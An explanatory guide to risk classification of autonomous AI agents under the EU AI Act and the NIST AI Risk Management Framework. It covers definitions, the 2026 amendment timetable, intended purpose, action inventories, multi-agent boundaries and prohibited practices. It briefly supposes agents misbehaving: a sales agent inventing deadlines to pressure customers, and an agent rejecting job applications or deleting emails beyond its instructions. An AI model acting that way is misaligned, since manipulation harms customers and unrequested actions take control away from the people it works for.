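# Classifying Autonomous AI Agents by Risk under the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

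## AI agents and the two frameworks

An AI agent is an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts towards a goal with limited human direction. Businesses and public bodies use agents to write software, handle customers' requests, screen documents and place orders. Whoever builds or runs an agent has to ask how much harm it could do and which rules apply. Two public texts are common starting points. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a binding law that sorts AI systems into categories and attaches duties to them. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Organisations that use it rate their own risks. Neither text has a category for agents, so an organisation has to classify them using definitions that cover all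 kinds of AI systems.

### From chatbot to agent

Suppose a patient needs to move a dentist's appointment. A chatbot can explain how to do it and draft a polite message. An agent with access to the patient's email and calendar can find a free afternoon, write to the practice, read the reply and enter the new time, all from one instruction. Both may use the same model, but the agent also has software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, and tools that the model operates through it, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment form. NIST, in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, describes this as the leading way to build agents today and notes that it lets a model take actions "beyond simple text output". The model is usually a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks.

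In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for evidence on the security of agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives a fuller description of an agent system, which contains at least one generative model and the scaffolding that equips it to take "a range of discretionary actions". The system can plan, may contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them, and can run with little or no human oversight. NIST excluded chatbots and systems that look up documents to improve their answers, unless they are set up to act autonomously. It also asked only about agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves. Moving the appointment meets that test because the dentist's diary stays changed after the conversation ends, but drafting a message that nobody sends does not.

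In practice, the boundary between agents and other AI systems is less clear. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public catalogue of agentic systems, states that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted, although researchers in cybernetics, artificial life and reinforcement learning have debated artificial agency for decades. Many products that began as chatbots can now search the web or run code, so a product's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an agent.

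### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It follows the pattern of EU product-safety law. A company that wants to sell a lift or a medical device in the EU must first show that the product meets safety requirements, usually with the help of technical standards, and public authorities can inspect it afterwards. The Act extends that approach to software and covers harms to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

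The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, presents the risk categories as a pyramid with four levels. The top level contains prohibited practices, now nine of them, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and manipulation that causes harm. The second level contains high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell but which carry the heaviest duties. A system is high-risk either because of its role in a regulated product or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. The third level contains systems with transparency duties. Chatbots are the standard example in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly commentary on the law, because a system that talks with people creates a risk of impersonation or deceit. Synthetic text, images, audio and video must also carry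 a mark showing that they are artificial. The bottom level contains all other systems, for which the Act adds almost no duties.

A system can belong to two risk levels at once, so the picture of a pyramid is a little misleading. For example, an agent that interviews job applicants over chat and scores their answers has to meet both the transparency duties and the high-risk ones.

General-purpose AI models fall outside the pyramid and have their own chapter, which Parliament and the Council, the body of national ministers, added to the Commission's original proposal. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. It becomes part of a system once somebody adds the other components that make it usable, such as an interface. The distinction is important for agents because one company often makes the model and another makes the agent, and the Act places separate duties on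 each.

Those duties depend on a company's role. Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for networks, reproduces the two definitions that matter most:

- A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. Whether it charges money makes no difference.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

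In the dentist example, the software firm that sells a booking agent under its own brand is the provider, and the dental practice that uses the agent to answer patients is the deployer. A patient whose private assistant writes to the practice has neither role. A firm that builds an agent for its own staff is both provider and deployer. The developer of the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and must follow the rules in the Act's separate chapter on those models.

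### The Commission's answer on agents

The Act does not define an agent, but the European Commission concludes in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, on its public help desk for the law, that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". Most descriptions, according to the Commission, agree that an agent receives and processes input from its environment and, on that basis, executes actions that may affect that environment. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model. It will usually also have some form of interface, which the Act's recitals treat as a component that helps turn a model into a system. An agent is therefore normally an AI system with a general-purpose AI model inside it, and the rules for both apply.

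The legal definition of an AI system in *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, supports that reading. It covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to generate outputs, including decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. An agent that books, buys or deletes things clearly fits this definition. The Commission qualifies its answer with "typically" and "usually" because people use "agent" for different kinds of software, and a model with no system around it would fall under the model rules alone.

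The European Commission singles out the prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities as especially relevant to agents, and warns that providers may have to design safeguards into an agent to comply. Transparency duties apply to agents that interact with people or generate content. A model's degree of autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is classified as having systemic risk, which brings extra obligations to assess and reduce risk. The abilities that make a model useful in agents can therefore increase its developer's duties, even if a particular agent built on it only reschedules appointments.

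The Commission describes its regulatory thinking as "only preliminary" because agents are recent and changing fast, and it leaves room for further strategies if the risks call for them. It has also issued a call for tenders that includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. The help-desk answer does not bind a court. Still, the argument from the definitions is strong, and it would be hard to read the Act as excluding agents. It is far less certain which category a given agent belongs in, especially when its provider sells it for almost any task.

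### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The Act's rules take effect in stages. In 2026, the EU changed the later stages through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply. The current dates are as follows.

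| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; the duty to mark synthetic content, for certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III |
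| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems connected with regulated products |

Before the amendment, the Annex III duties were due on 2 August 2026 and the product-related ones a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains the delay in its recitals. Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies meant to supervise the rules. The legislators believed this had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

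The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Without one, the provider has to work out for itself what a phrase in the Act requires and then persuade an authority that its interpretation is correct. *AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing on the timetable, describes how the standards were delayed. The Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in preparation. The extra time may therefore prove shorter than it looks, since a provider aiming for December 2027 still lacks most of the standards setting out how to comply.

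Besides moving dates, the amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, which affects agents in machinery and other products. It also softened a duty that applies to all providers and deployers, whatever the risk category of their system. They must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. Finally, the amendment added the ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, and also systems for which it is a foreseeable and reproducible result if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A general-purpose agent with an image tool can therefore fall under the ban even if its provider intends it for office work.

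For agents, then, the postponement covers only the high-risk duties. The prohibitions, the transparency rules and the rules for general-purpose AI models already apply.

### Draft guidelines on high-risk systems

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on how to tell whether a system is high-risk, with practical examples. They were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), and the Commission released a draft on 19 May. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) have three parts, which cover general principles, regulated products and the Annex III uses. They deal only with classification, and guidance on how to meet the duties is to follow separately.

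The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification do not appear to have become final by early December 2026. The public consultation was to end on 23 June, but Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended it by a month and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. A disclaimer in the general principles, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), describes the text as a draft open to feedback, so details and examples may change.

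Even the final guidelines will not be law, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the firm expects national market surveillance authorities to follow the Commission's reading, so the draft already has practical weight. Secure Privacy advises companies that depart from the guidelines to document their reasons. It is probably sensible to classify an agent using the draft now, record which version was used, and check the result again when the final text appears.

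### The NIST framework

NIST published its framework in January 2023, on instructions from Congress in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organisations of any size and in any sector, and nobody has to use it. Its definition of an AI system comes from the same international stock as the European one and likewise allows for "varying levels of autonomy", so agents fall within it too. The practical core consists of four functions:

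- Govern: the organisation sets its policies on AI risk, assigns responsibilities and builds a culture in which people take the risks seriously.
- Map: it establishes what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect, and identifies what might go wrong.
- Measure: it tests and monitors the system, with numbers or with qualitative judgement, before deployment and regularly afterwards.
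- Manage: it decides whether to go ahead, directs resources to the most important risks, and prepares to respond to incidents and recover from them.

NIST divides these functions into 72 smaller outcomes and stresses that they are not a checklist and need not be followed in order. Most users would put Govern in place and then start with Map. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework on 9 December 2026. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft pays new attention to agents but keeps the four functions and remains voluntary.

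The two texts define risk in nearly the same way, as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, but they differ in who rates it. The legislators behind the AI Act did most of the rating in advance by listing practices and uses, so a provider mainly has to check whether its system is on a list. The NIST framework has no such list and does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. It allows for differences in how much risk organisations will accept, so two companies could apply it faithfully to the same agent and reach different ratings.

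This freedom makes it harder for buyers to rate the risk of an agent that someone else built. NIST warns that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk, or may have used methods that do not match the buyer's. In early 2025, only 19.4% of the systems in *The AI Agent Index* had a published formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% had reports of external safety evaluations. Some developers may have done more without disclosing it, but buyers cannot use undisclosed work to rate an agent's risk.

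An organisation may well need both frameworks. An American company that sells an agent in the EU is subject to the AI Act wherever its offices are, and it may already use the NIST framework for its internal reviews. The two connect particularly in NIST's Govern function, whose first outcome is that the organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that apply to its AI. For an agent on the European market, that documentation should include the agent's category under the AI Act.

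## Describing the agent: its purpose, its actions and its boundary

Classification starts from a written description of the agent. It should cover what the agent is for, which actions it can take outside itself, which data and systems it reaches, whom it affects, and where the system ends. Classification under the AI Act depends mostly on the purpose and the boundary. A NIST rating draws on the whole description, because an organisation has to work out where the agent will operate and what might go wrong there. The same document can be used for both, and it should remain usable when the current NIST text is replaced. gHale reports that the draft successor is backward-compatible, so organisations that already use the framework will not have to change much.

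According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk before anybody uses it, and the provider must assess its intended use before placing it on the EU market or putting it into service. The provider therefore has to describe the system by then. The deployer will usually need to add to that description, since it knows which of its own mailboxes and databases it has connected.

### Intended purpose

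Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for that purpose is what the provider says in its instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. A sales page can therefore affect an agent's legal category.

A software firm that sells a booking agent to dental practices could state the agent's purpose as "Books, moves and cancels appointments at dental practices in reply to patients' messages". This is much better than "An intelligent assistant for healthcare", which could cover anything from sending reminders to suggesting a diagnosis. The European Commission expects providers to describe what a system does and to leave no ambiguity about its scope. A provider that intends its system for several settings should describe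 them all, since any one of them may make it high-risk.

Under Article 3(13), reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use outside the intended purpose. Suppose a practice manager studies the booking agent's records to decide which dental assistant to dismiss. If the provider never suggested this, it is misuse, and it does not by itself bring the agent into the employment area of Annex III. But if the provider's brochure recommends the agent for finding unproductive staff, the same use is part of the intended purpose. If a system is high-risk on other grounds, Article 9 requires its provider to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse.

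*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for providers, treats reasonably foreseeable uses as part of the threshold question in classification, alongside what deployers will use the agent for. It was written in April, a month before the Commission published draft guidelines that separate the two more sharply. The Commission's approach is closer to the legal definitions, although it also considers foreseeable uses for agents sold for general use.

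An agent that ranks job applicants stays within Annex III even if a recruiter confirms every ranking, because the European Commission holds that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or area of use. A human reviewer's role can matter later, when a provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption and has to show that the agent's task is narrow or preparatory.

### Agents marketed for everything

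Many agents have a broader purpose than booking dental appointments. A provider may sell an agent with a browser, a mailbox and access to files for any kind of office work and let the customer choose the tasks. Under paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission will deem a system's intended purpose to include high-risk uses if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. The system then qualifies as high-risk, even if no customer has used it for a high-risk task such as screening job applicants.

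The materials that determine an agent's intended purpose include contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which Article 3(12) does not name. A provider can use these documents to exclude a use, but a disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the presentation contradicts it. For example, the terms of service for an office agent might forbid recruitment, while the provider's website describes how a customer used the agent to turn 400 applications into a shortlist of ten. Under the Commission's approach, the agent would still count as intended for recruitment because the website example promotes that use.

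Limits on use should appear "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all the provider's materials. The provider should probably name the excluded tasks, such as ranking applicants or scoring borrowers, and check that its advertisements, demonstrations and templates are consistent with these exclusions.

In the draft, the Commission adds that broad marketing leads to this result "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. It is unclear whether this makes feasibility a condition or just describes the most obvious case. The difference hardly matters for most agents built on general-purpose AI models, since they can easily compare a CV with a job advertisement. It could matter for a simpler product, such as a widely advertised agent that only renames and sorts files.

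In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) interpret the draft strictly, treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses across all the relevant materials. The provider of a general agent then faces much the same choice that Nannini and colleagues had already described. It can restrict the agent's intended purpose, or build the agent to meet the most demanding requirements that its foreseeable uses would bring. Restricting the purpose may lose the provider customers in recruitment, credit or healthcare, while meeting those requirements is expensive if most customers only want help with their email.

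Nannini and colleagues also want the provider to enforce its exclusions technically, through the interfaces the agent uses to reach other software. They consider a general statement of exclusion too weak if customers can easily assemble a high-risk use from the tools on offer. The Commission's paragraph concerns how the provider describes the system and does not explicitly require technical barriers. Still, a provider that supplies a ready-made connection to recruitment software would struggle to persuade an authority that it excludes recruitment.

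The provider makes this assessment itself, under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities. It can take doubtful cases to those authorities or to the Commission's help desk.

### The action inventory

A statement of purpose gives only a rough idea of what an agent can do. Gardhouse and colleagues recount a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The task was to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit, none of which resembles an Annex III use case. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version that Anthropic later tried at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but a list of the agent's possible actions would have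 shown how it could lose money.

Nannini and colleagues consider such a list the provider's most basic task. It should include every external action the agent can perform, all the data it can access or generate, every system it connects to, and all the people whose rights it can affect. They then put four questions to each tool:

- Does it process personal data? If so, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies.
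- Does it interface with a connected product or a related service? That can trigger the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data from such products.
- Does it publish or moderate content on a platform? That can trigger the Digital Services Act.
- Does it operate within a regulated sector, such as medical devices or investment services? The sector's own rules may then apply.

These questions identify laws other than the AI Act. To classify the agent under the Act as well, the provider can add a question about whether the action contributes to a decision about a person in one of the eight Annex III areas. For the NIST rating, it helps to record whether anyone can undo the action. An inventory for the dental booking agent might begin like this:

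| Action | System and data | People affected | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message | Practice mailbox; names, contact details, some health information | Patients, and relatives who write for them | Nothing changes |
| Look for a free time | Practice diary; bookings and staff hours | Patients and staff | Nothing changes |
| Move or cancel an appointment | Practice diary, with permission to edit | The patient, and anyone waiting for a place | Usually, if the old time is still free |
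| Send a reply | Practice mailbox, with permission to send | Whoever receives it | No |

Each of these actions involves personal data, so the GDPR applies, but none evaluates a person for a purpose listed in Annex III. If the provider added a feature that suggested diagnoses from patients' messages, it would also have to check whether the agent had become a medical device. Nannini and colleagues group scheduling with diagnosis in a table of common agents and label the whole healthcare category high-risk. They are more careful in their discussion, where the classification depends on whether the agent's intended purpose meets the definition of a medical device. A booking agent that only manages a diary would not obviously meet it.

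The inventory should record every action the agent's connections permit, regardless of its instructions. For example, an agent that summarises emails only needs to read them. If its connection also lets it delete them, the inventory should include deletion, because the model might not follow an instruction not to delete. An agent can accumulate many permissions, since it can hold credentials for a customer database, a mailbox, cloud servers and a payment system at the same time.

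The column for affected people will include many who never use the agent, such as the recipient of an email or the owner of an account that the agent changes. Recording whether they are individuals or companies is useful because several Annex III use cases cover only the evaluation of natural persons. For example, the European Commission says that a system that judges companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets is not high-risk as long as the provider does not intend it to evaluate anyone's personal finances.

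A list of single actions cannot show every way an agent might combine them. Nannini and colleagues calculate that an agent with *k* tools, taking *n* steps in a row, has up to *kⁿ* possible paths. Ten tools and six steps allow up to a million paths. Some combinations are more dangerous than their parts. For example, reading a private mailbox and posting on a public website may each be acceptable, but together they can leak a patient's records. Since nobody can list every path, the provider has to look for the combinations that could do serious harm.

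The inventory is Step 9 in a sequence of twelve, which Nannini and colleagues number from 0 to 11:

0. Decide whether the product is an AI system, and how many systems it contains.
1. Check whether it contains a general-purpose AI model and who has the duties for that model.
2. Classify the system and document the reasoning.
3. Set up a quality management system.
4. Set up risk management for health, safety and fundamental rights.
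5. Establish rules for training and test data, and for the data the agent gathers in use.
6. Design the logging, transparency and human oversight.
7. Protect the agent against AI-specific attacks and limit its permissions.
8. Check whether the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, applies.
9. List the agent's actions, data, connections and affected people, and identify the other laws they trigger.
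10. Carry out the conformity assessment, which checks a high-risk system against the legal requirements.
11. Monitor the agent after release, including for changes in its behaviour.

Nannini and colleagues call the inventory of an agent's actions foundational, but they leave it until Step 9, which is rather late. A provider can hardly classify an agent in Step 2, or decide in Step 6 which actions need a person's approval, without knowing what the agent can do. It makes more sense to draw up the inventory at the start and return to it in Step 9 to look for other laws that apply.

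### Where the system ends

Some agents delegate work to other agents, which makes it harder to say where one system ends and another begins. Nannini and colleagues consider an orchestrating agent with three specialist sub-agents, for retrieval, code and email drafts. They conclude that the arrangement could count as one AI system or four, depending on whether the sub-agents are on the market independently or work only as internal components. The answer affects how many conformity assessments the provider may face.

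For deciding whether the arrangement is high-risk, the European Commission looks at what the parts do together. It treats several AI systems as one if they form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. Paragraph 75 of the draft extends this to agents that work through linked actions, provided that together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. The rule is there to stop providers from avoiding the category by splitting a product into parts that look harmless on their own. A hiring agent could have the following structure:

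```
Recruiter requests a shortlist
  |
  +-- Orchestrating agent: divides the work, assembles the shortlist
        |
        +-- Collector: gathers applications, puts them in one format
        |      --> sends the formatted applications to the assessor
        |
        +-- Assessor: scores applicants against the job description
        |      --> sends the scores to the orchestrating agent
        |
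        +-- Scheduler: books interviews with people the recruiter picks
               --> sends the times to the recruiter and applicants
```

The assessor evaluates job applicants, which is an Annex III use case, and the orchestrating agent turns the scores into a shortlist. Both clearly belong to the same high-risk system. The collector only does clerical work, but the Article 6(3) exemption would not apply to it here, because the system as a whole influences key aspects of the hiring decision. The collector might qualify for the exemption if it were a separate product.

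The scheduler is more likely to stay outside the high-risk category. Under paragraph 76, a strictly procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can still qualify for the exemption, but only if it is genuinely separable and does not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence the examination of an individual case. A component can also be out of scope altogether, and so need no exemption, if it is genuinely separable, goes into service independently and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A scheduler seems to fit that description if the company also uses it for ordinary meetings and it books interviews only after the recruiter has chosen whom to interview. It would no longer fit if it dropped applicants who replied late. Nannini and colleagues likewise place an agent in the recruitment use case if it routes interview scheduling according to applicants'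 attributes.

Whether the collector falls inside the boundary depends on how broadly the Commission means "feed". If the word covers any component whose output the assessor uses, even a plain file converter is inside. A narrower reading would cover only components that select, group or summarise what the assessor receives. The Commission's concern about circumvention favours the broader reading, so a cautious provider would include the collector.

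Two agents are not one system merely because they share software. If the agent that handles the company's travel runs on the same platform but plays no part in hiring, the rule on combined purposes is no reason to include it in the hiring system. If the parts of a combined system come from different firms, Article 25 helps determine who has the provider's duties.

A wide boundary also makes sense for the NIST rating, since NIST's description of an agent system covers sub-agents. An organisation that rated each sub-agent separately could miss an error that passes from one to another. For example, the collector might misread the dates of an applicant's last job, and the assessor might then give a low score for lack of experience, so the scheduler would never contact the applicant.

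### Agents whose users choose the task

Classifying an agent by its intended purpose requires the provider to say in advance what the agent is for, which may be unrealistic for a general agent. A user can ask the same agent to plan a holiday and then to compare job applicants, months after the provider finished its documentation. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the general-purpose design and adaptability of agents make their context of use hard to determine beforehand. Systems with significant effects could then escape the Act's main duties. In their view, the Act is tacitly based on the assumptions that a system has clear limits and a fairly stable level of risk once it is on the market, and both are harder to defend for agents.

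The Commission's presumption about broadly marketed agents partly answers this objection. A provider cannot escape the high-risk category by refusing to say what its agent is for, because the intended purpose will then include the high-risk uses. The presumption is less effective against a provider that carefully and consistently excludes those uses. Its agent may still be able to rank job applicants, and some users will ask it to.

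Under Article 25(1) of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. For example, a company that uses a general office agent for recruitment, against the provider's clear instructions, would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems itself.

If a manager asks the office agent only once to compare five applicants, it is less clear whether the company has changed the agent's purpose or the manager has simply misused it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, meant to explain when the rule applies. Even if one request is enough to change the purpose, the manager is unlikely to realise that it has made the company the provider of a high-risk AI system.

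The company may also struggle to comply. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 25(2) has required the original provider to help the new provider with technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access. However, Gardhouse and colleagues note that these duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the original provider out of the high-risk category can therefore deprive the company of this help.

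Neither rule fits well when the agent takes a high-risk step that nobody requested. A user might ask an agent to clear an inbox, and the agent might reject several job applications because they look weak. If the provider excluded recruitment and the user never mentioned it, neither seems to have intended that use. An inventory of what the agent can do is more helpful here than a statement of purpose, because it would show beforehand that the agent could read applications and answer them without approval.

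But the inventory can become outdated if the agent finds new tools while running. Nannini and colleagues point out that the operators of such tools fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories. Article 25(4) requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a provider cannot have an agreement with a service it did not know about when it assessed the agent. The simplest remedy is to restrict the agent to an approved list of tools and update the inventory whenever the list changes. A provider that wants to give the agent more freedom should at least record where it may look for tools, which data it may send to them and what it may do with them without asking for approval.

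## Testing the agent against the EU risk categories

After describing its agent, the provider can compare the description with the AI Act's lists. It starts with Article 5, on prohibited practices, because documentation and human oversight cannot make a prohibited practice lawful. The provider then checks the two routes into the high-risk category. Article 6(1) covers regulated products and their safety components, and Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. An agent that meets either test is high-risk, except that an Annex III system may qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3). The provider also checks the transparency duties in Article 50, which can apply whether or not the agent is high-risk.

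### Prohibited practices

Few providers would build a social scoring system or live facial recognition for the police by accident. Manipulation is a more realistic danger for an agent that talks to customers and has a sales target. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, gives the current wording of Article 5(1)(a). The prohibition has four elements:

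- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a hotel's agent tells a guest that only two rooms are left when there are forty. This is deceptive and may break consumer law, but a guest who books a day early as a result has hardly suffered significant harm. The harm is much more likely to count as significant if an agent that sells home repairs convinces an owner that a sound roof is about to collapse, and the owner borrows €30,000 to replace it.

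Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The prohibition doesn't require deception, but it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. An agent with access to a customer's bank transactions could detect that the customer runs out of money before payday and offer an expensive loan at that moment. Even if every statement in the offer were true, the provider would have to consider whether the agent was exploiting the customer's economic situation in a way likely to cause significant harm.

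Article 5(1)(a) and (b) both cover the effect of a system as well as its objective, so a harmless statement of purpose protects the provider much less here than under Annex III. An agent rewarded for completed sales might start inventing deadlines because customers respond to them. The provider could argue that nobody chose the technique, because Article 5(1)(a) includes the word "purposefully". That argument seems weak once complaints have arrived and the provider has left the agent running, and Article 5(1)(b) does not contain the word.

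The safeguards the Commission expects could include tests with simulated customers who are confused, elderly or in debt. A provider could also prevent the agent from stating a price, deadline or stock level that it has not retrieved from a database.

Several other prohibitions cover using a system as well as selling it, so a deployer can break them with an agent sold for another purpose. A company might tell a browsing agent to collect faces indiscriminately from the web for a facial recognition database, or ask a meeting assistant to report which employees look bored. Article 5 prohibits both, although it allows systems that infer emotions at work or in education for medical or safety reasons. The newest prohibition, on sexual images, is narrower for deployers. According to the recitals, a deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, not if the system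 produces some accidentally.

An agent can fall outside a prohibition and still be high-risk. A call-centre agent that infers anger from customers' voices is not covered by the ban on inferring the emotions of people at work, provided that it analyses only the customers. But Annex III lists emotion recognition, so the provider still has to apply the high-risk tests.

### Regulated products and their safety components

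Article 6(1) applies to a system only if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or be intended as a safety component of such a product. Those laws must also require a third party to assess the product's conformity before it goes on the market. The third party is usually a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products.

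The laws in Annex I cover machinery, toys, lifts, boats, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars, aircraft and several other kinds of product. An agent that only does office work will rarely be one of these products or part of one, but an agent that gives medical advice or controls equipment is more likely to be. The agent doesn't have to come inside the product, because the European Commission includes systems supplied as a software update, an add-on or a remote service. A heating company that connects a cloud-based agent to boilers already in people's homes must therefore carry out this test.

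#### The amended definition

A safety component is a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The original definition in Article 3(14) did not explain what a safety function was. In July 2026, the legislators added that a component fulfils one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. They also added three paragraphs to Article 6:

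- Under paragraph 1a, a system is not a safety component if its only use is in non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Under paragraph 1b, a system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, even if paragraph 1a would otherwise exclude it.
- Under paragraph 1c, a third-party assessment does not count if the law requires it solely because of other risks, such as radio interference that does not affect health or safety.

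According to recital 7, the European Parliament and Council changed the definition because it left providers unsure whether their systems were safety components and risked making more systems high-risk than the danger justified. Read broadly, the old definition might have covered any AI that automated part of a lift or a boiler. Under the recital, a system does not fulfil a safety function merely because it operates within a regulated product.

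An AI system is therefore not a safety component merely because it automates a task or adds convenience, but it can be one if its failure would be dangerous. The European Commission illustrates this with two systems for household heating. One optimises combustion in a gas appliance to save energy. It is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could cause an explosion, a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. The other adjusts the heating schedule to the household's habits. It is not a safety component if its failure would only leave people cold or raise their bills.

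The Commission wrote this example in May, using the old definition, but it fits the amended text well. A provider chooses its system's purpose, so it has considerable control over whether the system has a safety function. It has much less control over the result of the failure test, which depends on what the agent can do to the product. For example, calling a boiler agent a "comfort assistant" would not keep it from meeting the failure test if it could switch off the ventilation.

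Failure includes wrong outputs, late responses and a gradual decline in performance, as well as complete breakdown. The danger has to be more than theoretical, and the Commission excludes purely financial loss, damage to reputation and minor inconvenience. It would be sensible to apply the test to every action in the agent's inventory that can change the product's physical state. An agent that reads a lift's fault log and sends the caretaker a weekly summary is easy to clear, but one that decides when the brakes need inspection is harder, because detecting the need for safety maintenance is one of the Commission's examples of a safety function.

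The new paragraphs leave it slightly unclear whether danger to property alone counts. Article 3(14) covers danger to property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. If a convenience system could flood an empty building without endangering anyone, its provider might argue that paragraph 1a excludes the system and that paragraph 1b does not reverse the exclusion. The omission may just be careless drafting, and a cautious provider would not rely on this argument to classify its system.

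#### The third-party assessment

A safety component is not high-risk under Article 6(1) if the law allows every manufacturer of the product to assess it without a notified body. Some laws in Annex I let a manufacturer choose to do this only if it follows harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council confirm in recital 20 that a manufacturer keeps this choice when it puts a high-risk AI system in its product. An AI system can therefore be high-risk even if no notified body examines the product.

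The duties that follow a high-risk classification depend on which section of Annex I covers the product. For products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product's own rules. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, and each sector's laws are to incorporate corresponding requirements later. Osborne Clarke's text lists the Machinery Regulation in Section B, where the 2026 amendment placed it. An agent that controls the emergency stops of warehouse robots may therefore still be high-risk, but most of the resulting requirements will be in machinery law.

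The dental booking agent is not high-risk under this test because it is neither a regulated product nor part of one. If a new feature turned it into a medical device, the medical device rules would also determine whether a notified body must be involved.

### The uses listed in Annex III

An agent that has nothing to do with a regulated product can still be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its use is listed in Annex III, which groups specific uses into eight areas. The table shortens the legal wording, so a provider should check the full text before classifying an agent.

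| Area | Main listed uses |
|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Remote identification; categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics; emotion recognition |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| 3. Education and vocational training | Deciding admission; evaluating learning outcomes; assessing the right level of education; detecting cheating in tests |
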